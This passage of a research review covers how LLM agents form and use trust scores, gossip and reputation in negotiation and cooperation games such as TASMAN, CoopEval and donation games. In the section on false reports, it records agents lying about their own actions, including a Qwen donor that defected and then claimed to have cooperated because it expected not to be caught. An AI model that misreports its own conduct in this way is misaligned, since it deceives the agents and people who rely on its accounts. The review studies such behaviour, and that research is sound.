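| Rubric, scores only | 41.0 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 43.0 |
| Rubric, old scores replayed with instructions | 49.0 | 65.0 | – | – |
| Rubric, instructions throughout | 52.0 | 58.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Free-form, scores only | 46.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Free-form, old scores replayed with instructions | 50.0 | 61.5 | – | – |
| Free-form, instructions throughout | 53.5 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 52.5 |

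Scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate in any condition. They may still have had some effect on Gemini agents, whose rate in the setting with one hard bargainer was 6.5 to 12 points higher with all three scoring methods than without scores. In the same setting, Grok agents' rate was about 9 or 10 points lower with the beta score or the rubric than without scores.

With instructions, Grok agents agreed more often in all six comparisons, by 9 to 23 points. In the setting with one hard bargainer, free-form and beta scores also raised what honest parties earned above their minimums by 43% to 45%.

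Gemini agents gained less, although their free-form scores were the most accurate in the main setting. In that setting, their agreement rate was 47% both with free-form scores and without any scores. Their largest gain was 16 points, with free-form scores, instructions and one hard bargainer.

The instructions did not work without informative scores. When every score stayed at 0.5, agreement was 5 to 5.5 points lower than with no scores in three of the four columns. Scores that agents formed themselves did better than fixed ones in all twelve comparisons.

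Random scores are a tougher benchmark than no scores. Grok agents agreed 5 and 10 points more often with random scores than with none, though neither difference is statistically significant. If the effect is real, it is probably because the instructions encourage agents to settle with high-scoring partners, and a random draw usually gives at least one honest party a high score. Real scores still beat random ones in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but for Grok the advantage was only 4 to 7 points in the main setting and 2.5 to 13 in the other. The clearest evidence that accurate scores matter comes from the setting with one hard bargainer, where free-form scores beat random ones by 13 points for Grok and 19 for Gemini.

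### The trust-agreement gap

Replaying scores from the scores-only games rules out the possibility that Grok's gains came from instructed agents negotiating differently, seeing different behavior from their partners and therefore forming different scores. With one hard bargainer, adding instructions to the replayed scores raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the original games. Letting agents form new scores under the instructions made no further significant difference. The agents in the scores-only games therefore had useful information that they did not fully use.

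Sarker and colleagues call the unused part the trust-agreement gap. For a model and the scores it has formed, the gap is the highest agreement rate that any instruction for using those scores could achieve, minus the rate the model actually achieves.

The exact gap between the scores-only prompt and the best possible instruction is unknown because nobody can try every instruction. But each instruction researchers try sets a lower bound, because the best one must do at least as well. With beta scores and one hard bargainer, Grok agents agreed in 35.5% of games under the scores-only prompt and in 66% when they had the same scores plus instructions. The estimated gap is therefore at least 30.5 points. Since 64.5% of the scores-only games failed, better use of the scores could have avoided at least 47% of those failures.

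In the main setting, the replay raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers ran no replay for Gemini, and adding instructions changed its agreement rate by no more than 4 points in either direction. Neither result proves the gap is zero, since different instructions might have worked better.

Grok agents with beta scores or the rubric did worse under the scores-only prompt than without scores, so part of the replay's largest gains over that prompt only made up for this loss. Compared with no scores, the replay added 16 to 20.5 points.

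The gap, as defined, also may not measure the value of the scores. Telling agents to accept any deal above their minimum, whoever proposed it, would probably raise agreement substantially without using the scores. The comparison with fixed scores is more informative, because both groups of agents had the same instructions. Replayed scores led to 12.5 to 17 points more agreement than fixed ones, and the difference was significant in all six comparisons. However, their advantage over random scores was only 2.5 to 3.5 points in the main setting and 6 to 10.5 in the other.

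### Why accurate scores were not enough

Many games failed because an honest hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that every honest party could have accepted. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of failed games among Gemini agents with scores, and in up to 48% among Grok agents. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in less than 1% of these cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. One agent expected both the transport department and the saboteur to reject a proposal, so it rejected it too. The transport department accepted, and the agent's vote blocked the deal.

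The agents used the scores when voting. Among offers above the voter's minimum, they accepted those from high-scoring proposers 9 to 40 points more often than those from low-scoring ones. But refusing a good offer because the saboteur made it does not produce an agreement. Honest parties also had to accept more of one another's offers. The instructions raised Grok's acceptance of offers from high-scoring proposers by 7 to 12 points, as its hard bargainers began to treat a trusted partner's offer as probably the best they would get.

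Gemini's hard bargainers disregarded their trust scores in 74% to 94% of the cases where their vote blocked a deal, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok's. One reasoned that it had to reject an offer because it was a hard bargainer. Its role instructions favor rejection and tell it to ignore time pressure and pressure from others. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they resolve conflicting instructions rather than how well they understand trust.

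Better detection did not reliably lead to more agreement, even for Grok. When Grok agents with free-form scores and instructions gave everyone a starting score of 0.1 instead of 0.9, they detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often, but their agreement rate was 51.5%, compared with 53.5% with the higher starting score.

In an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 similarly failed to act on its predictions of a partner's behavior. Two players scored only if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one, and GPT-4's partner alternated between the two. By the fifth round, GPT-4 could predict the partner's next choice, yet it kept choosing its own preferred option. When prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing, it started to alternate in the sixth round.

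In a different game, Gemini 2.5 Flash also responded weakly to its partner's record. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), three copies of a model and one scripted partner tried to escape from a room by combining the answers to four puzzles. Agents could pay a coin to check a puzzle that was not their own, and they carried a written summary from game to game. When the partner was always right, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks with memory than without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.7 checks per game with memory and 6.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike TASMAN, this experiment cannot show whether the model failed to recognize a reliable partner or recognized it and kept checking.

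Some newer models act on such evidence much better. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which an agent decides three times in a row whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The rules fix all costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best choice each time. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

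In some of the errors, the models reacted in the right direction but too strongly. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was an ordinary contract after a partner's success and a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure, so they paid for more protection than they needed.

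Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have worked out about their partners, which is better information than any reciprocity score could provide. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight earlier errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. These numbers are small because most of the models' decisions in this test were right with or without the probabilities, but they suggest that replacing an imperfect score with a perfect one would not be enough for every model.

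### How far this applies to reciprocity

TASMAN tests whether agents can form and use partner-specific scores, which Diau's design requires, but not whether the scores sustain mutual help. An agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives up points. When SkyDrop accepts a deal worth 83, it gets 21 points more than if the talks fail, and gives up only the chance of a better deal. A higher agreement rate therefore doesn't show that an agent would give up points to help a partner with a high score.

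The scores reflect whether a partner is consistent and keeps its word, as well as whether it helps, so a partner can earn a high score without ever doing the agent a favor. The prompt tells agents that the others are scoring them too, which might encourage them to behave well, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

Agents also cannot leave the group or replace the saboteur. The closest they come to dropping a partner is to give up on winning its vote and design a deal for everyone else. Proposers did this in at most 13% of classified proposals without scores, 19% to 37% with scores alone, and 41% to 52% when instructions were added. Scores appear to encourage this form of exclusion. But the saboteur still votes in every round, so if even one honest party holds out, the saboteur can again block the deal.

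Finally, the saboteur never stops sabotaging, so old evidence against it stays valid, which favors scores that give more weight to past behavior. When Sarker and colleagues recalculated the moving averages with different weights on the old score, average detection rose from 85% at a weight of 0.5 to 92% at 0.9. In a reciprocal relationship, an agent must also notice when a partner that once refused to help has become helpful, and a score weighted toward the past is slow to show this.

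Chen's game includes partners that improve. When the scripted partner gave a wrong answer in the first game and right ones in the next ten, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 kept checking more often than they did with a partner that had never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as if it had no memory of the partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more often than it did with a perfect partner.

The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's puzzle after wrong answers in the first two games, but only 24% when the wrong answers came in the first and fifth games. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. A moving average with a weight of 0.7 on the old score would instead penalize the second pattern more. After eleven games, failures in the first two games would have lowered the score by about 0.02, and failures in the first and fifth by about 0.04, because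 the fifth game was more recent. A calculated score can therefore recover from an early run of failures that a model relying on its own written summary continues to hold against a partner.

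## When partners keep changing

The five parties in TASMAN faced one another in all 20 games, so they had many chances to use what they had learned about each other. In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, which would make its record of that partner useless. A partner that expects this has little incentive to build a good record.

### How many agents private records can cover

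A short calculation gives the largest group in which private records can deter cheating. It is original and does not come from any of the studies. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.99. After the present round, the game lasts another 0.99/0.01 = 99 rounds on average. If a program pairs n agents at random in every round, an agent meets any given partner in one round out of n − 1, so it can expect

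99/(n − 1)

more meetings with its present partner.

Suppose only the injured partner retaliates, by defecting in every later meeting. An agent that defects gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in that meeting. In each later meeting with the same partner, it gets 1 point instead of 3, a loss of 2. Nobody else knows about the defection, so the agent's other relationships stay the same. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if the two agents can expect at least one more meeting.

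| Agents | Expected later meetings | Gain from defecting now | Expected later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

With more than 100 agents, agents do better by cheating no matter how accurate the records are. The limit is lower if agents retaliate less harshly or the game is shorter. It falls to 50 agents if cheated partners play tit-for-tat, and to 10 if they retaliate permanently but the continuation probability is 0.9.

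Lasting ties remove this limit. An agent that plays only with four regular partners can expect about 25 later meetings with each, regardless of population size. In Hruschka and Henrich's population of 400, a pair of cliquish agents could expect 0.96/0.04 = 24 more meetings once their chance of meeting again had settled at about 0.96. Under random pairing with a continuation probability of 0.99, a pair in that population could expect only 0.25 more meetings.

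Diau's design therefore works in large populations only if agents can choose their partners. Ties also give an agent a reason to treat strangers well, because a stranger may become a regular partner. Suppose a regular partnership brings 24 more meetings, and an agent without one would earn 1 point in each of those rounds instead of 3. Cooperating with a stranger then earns at least as much on average as defecting if the chance of forming a partnership is at least 1 in 24, or about 4%. The chance has to be higher if the agent could easily find another partner.

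### CoopEval's four mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested how changing partners affects LLM agents. They used the same four games as *The Memory Curse* and had six models play one another and copies of themselves. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers added four mechanisms to the one-shot games, one at a time.

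With repetition, the same players meet every round, see the last three rounds and know there is an 80% chance of another round. With reputation, the program draws new partners at random every round and shows each agent its partner's recent games. A basic version lists only the partner's own games. A fuller version adds what the partner's earlier opponents had done before those games, what their opponents had done, and so on.

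A mediator follows a published plan and plays for any agent that delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does, so an agent that delegates cannot be exploited. A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose a defector must pay its partner 2 points in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating then earns more whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel out. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

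The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
| Reputation, basic | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 | – |
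| Reputation, fuller | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 | – |
| Mediators | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 | 100.0 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 | 99.9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this score equals the cooperation rate, with later rounds counting for less. In the trust game it reflects only the first player's choices, because once the first player cooperates, the two players earn a combined 20 points whether the second player shares the money or keeps it all. The trust scores can therefore be high even when the second player exploits the first, but the mechanisms rank in the same order when these scores are left out.

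### Why cooperation fell with new partners

In CoopEval, changing partners cut cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 77% to 41%, even though agents in the reputation condition had much better information than private records provide. The program showed them accurate histories of how a partner had treated others, so they did not depend on gossip. They needed this information because, at a continuation probability of 0.8, they could expect only four more rounds. By the calculation above, private records could then support cooperation among at most five agents. CoopEval does not test changing partners with private records alone, so it cannot show how much the shared histories helped.

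Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of the four mechanisms if the continuation probability is high enough. The models cooperated less when they had the fuller histories, although in theory these should help. Suppose A defects against B because B has cheated someone. If C sees only A's own games, it cannot tell this punishment from cheating. With the fuller history, C can see what B did and excuse A.

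Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that histories are harder for agents to use than contracts. A contract states how the payoffs change, but an agent has to work out from a history how other players will act and how to respond. The agents also had no way to agree on what counts as bad behavior. In the reputation games, 58% of their written justifications mentioned uncertainty about other players, and almost none mentioned reciprocity.

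The agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Timing may explain some of this apparent reversal of reciprocity, because partners without a history appear only in the first round, before any agent has had a bad experience.

Another odd result is that cooperation under reputation seemed to fall as the game became more likely to continue. With the basic version, the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 54% at a continuation probability of 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. The scoring could produce this pattern without any change in behavior. Tewolde and colleagues weight each round by the chance that the game reaches it, so a higher continuation probability gives later rounds more weight and lowers the score if cooperation declines after the first round. With the fuller version, the rates were 47%, 36% and 41%,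 with no clear trend.

The last column of the table shows the results of simulated competition between the models. All models began with equal shares of the population, and those that earned more grew their share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, it raised the average score from 58.7 to 99.2. No model changed its behavior, but models that cooperated well with one another displaced the rest, so agents increasingly met partners that suited them. The researchers could not run the calculation for reputation because it needs a separate result for every pairing of models, and agents in the reputation games constantly switched partners.

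All six models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol used evidence about its partners almost perfectly in Chu and Huang's scenarios, so newer models may also read shared histories better.

### Gossip between agents that meet only once

Reports help because they increase the number of agents that can punish a defector. If m agents know about a defection and would all retaliate, the defector can expect 99m/(n − 1) later meetings with them. Among 1,000 agents, this figure reaches 1 when m is 11, so the injured agent needs to convince only ten others.

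In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu and colleagues tested an extreme case in which no two agents meet twice, so an agent's record of its partner cannot affect how it treats that partner later. They prove that self-interested agents should always defect if only the two participants know what happened between them.

Their main experiment used nine agents. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. The recipient then writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent can read all past messages and its own memories before it acts. The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted.

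Gossip could work if agents never helped anyone whom a message had accused of defecting. An agent alternates between donor and recipient, so if it keeps helping, it loses 1 point each time it is the donor and gains 5 in its next round as recipient. If it refuses, it keeps the 1 point but gets no more help. Helping is at least as good as refusing when 5γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 0.2, where γ is the value of a point in the agent's next round relative to a point now. The main experiment set γ at 0.99.

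The researchers also replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, either telling agents what the digits meant or leaving them to guess. In another version, donors could publish their own accounts of what they had done. The cooperation rates, in percent over five runs, were:

| | No gossip | Gossip | 0 or 1, meaning given | 0 or 1, meaning not given | Gossip and donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
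| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 | 71 |
| Average | 6 | 86 | 77 | 43 | 58 |

Gossip had a far larger effect in Zhu's study than in RepuNet, where removing it lowered cooperation by only two to four points. Zhu's agents had only gossip, while RepuNet's also had their own experience of their partners. Observers made a similarly large difference for Leung's learning agents.

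Some models clearly responded to the incentives. DeepSeek with reasoning cooperated in 80% of decisions when γ was 0.5 and in none when γ was 0.1, which is below the threshold. GPT-4o mini cooperated at least 99% of the time at all three values of γ, so its high rate is weak evidence of reciprocity.

Telling agents that the game would last exactly 36 rounds reduced cooperation to 2% or less in six of the eight models, even with gossip. The friendly or critical tone of the messages alone therefore probably did not produce the cooperation. However, the prompts also included advice on game theory, such as reasoning backward from a known last round, which may have encouraged defection in these games. The supposedly endless games also lasted 36 rounds, the maximum possible because nine agents form only 36 pairs and no pair could meet twice.

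Gossip worked less well in some other games. In a prisoner's dilemma among five agents, cooperation with gossip averaged 65%, and Llama reached only 17%. In an investment game, Kimi and Gemini agents invested nothing even with gossip. The best result came from a simulated market in which buyers reviewed sellers. Sellers running on DeepSeek with reasoning offered high-quality products 99% of the time with reviews and 11% without them.

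### False reports and shared mistakes

A private record contains only what an agent has experienced, so nobody else can falsify it, whereas reports depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues describe, a recipient earns the same whatever it writes, so it has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. Some agents wrote false reports. A Qwen agent that had just received help publicly condemned the donor for defecting, and a Gemini agent thanked a donor that had given it nothing.

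Donors had a stronger reason to lie about themselves. In one game, a Qwen donor defected in the first round but reported that it had cooperated, reasoning that others would not know whether to believe it or the recipient. When donors could publish such reports, Llama, Kimi and Qwen agents described their own actions truthfully less than half the time, and their cooperation collapsed. Average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, though the researchers conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models, as it did in five of the eight.

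The system held up better against outside attackers. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. An agent knows what it has done, so it can recognize when another agent lies about it. But this test included only two liars, and Sen's reciprocating couriers coped with colluding liars only until the liars made up about a fifth of the group.

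A false or mistaken public report also does more damage than an error in a private record. With the payoffs from the earlier calculation, an agent in a group of 20 that defects by accident loses about 10 points if one partner never forgives it. If everyone reads about the defection and nobody forgives it, the expected loss is 2 × 99 = 198 points. Gossip is a strong deterrent because it reaches many agents, but this increases the harm from errors just as much, so agents that rely on public reports need to be more forgiving.

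*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains how disagreements multiply when agents judge one another privately and information is noisy. Suppose C thinks well of B and D does not. If A refuses to help B, C counts this against A, while D considers it justified. C and D now disagree about A too, and will disagree about whoever next helps or refuses A. The best-known rules for judging reputations avoid such disagreements by assuming that a central authority assigns everyone a public reputation.

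Sharing opinions can bring agents back into agreement, but they may agree on something false. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) simulates learning agents that average their opinions with those of everyone within a certain distance. Opinions stay private when that distance is zero, and the whole population shares one opinion when it is unlimited. Averaging also dilutes good evidence. If one agent has been cheated and holds an opinion of −1, and four others have seen nothing and hold 0, all five end up at −0.2.

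An agent can use both its own record and reports from others. Pal and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which people often combined the two. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) discusses two simulation studies in which players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. For an LLM agent, reports could set a stranger's starting score, which the agent's own experience would gradually replace. In the beta reputation system, if three favorable reports each counted as a third of a good act, a stranger would start with a score of 2/3 instead of 1/2. If the stranger then refused to help, its score would fall to 1/2. Reports would matter most at the first meeting, when the agent has no evidence of its own, and a false report would soon lose its influence.

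### Which remedies avoid central rules

Private gossip fits the first section's definition of "without central rules", and so do lasting ties if agents form and cut them on their own.

The public log in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* makes the system a borderline case of decentralization. Zhu and colleagues call their agents fully decentralized, and each agent decides for itself whom to help and what to write. But the program assigns partners, requires every recipient to report, and keeps a permanent log that everyone can read. Outside a simulation, someone would have to run that log and prevent agents from deleting messages or posting under false names. For large populations, the researchers suggest storing the messages externally and retrieving only those about the current partner, much like a public review database. They treat such a log as shared infrastructure because it does not evaluate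 anyone.

Cooperation also depends on whether agents can interpret the messages. When agents received digits without an explanation, o4-mini's cooperation rate was 20%, compared with 99% when the designers explained them. Words such as "criticism" need no explanation because the models learned their meaning in training. Agents can therefore share a standard without a central rule, though the researchers acknowledge that their cooperation then relies partly on human ideas about reputation.

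CoopEval's reputation condition does not meet the definition, because the program publishes every partner's history. Wu's learning agents do not meet it either, because their program rewards them directly for being well regarded. It includes the population's average opinion of each agent in that agent's reward.

Mediators and contracts, which had the highest average scores in CoopEval before selection, rely most on an authority. The agents wrote the terms and voted on them, but the program carried out the mediator's plan and collected the payments. Without enforcement, a contract is only a promise, and an agent would again need its partner's record to decide whether to believe it.
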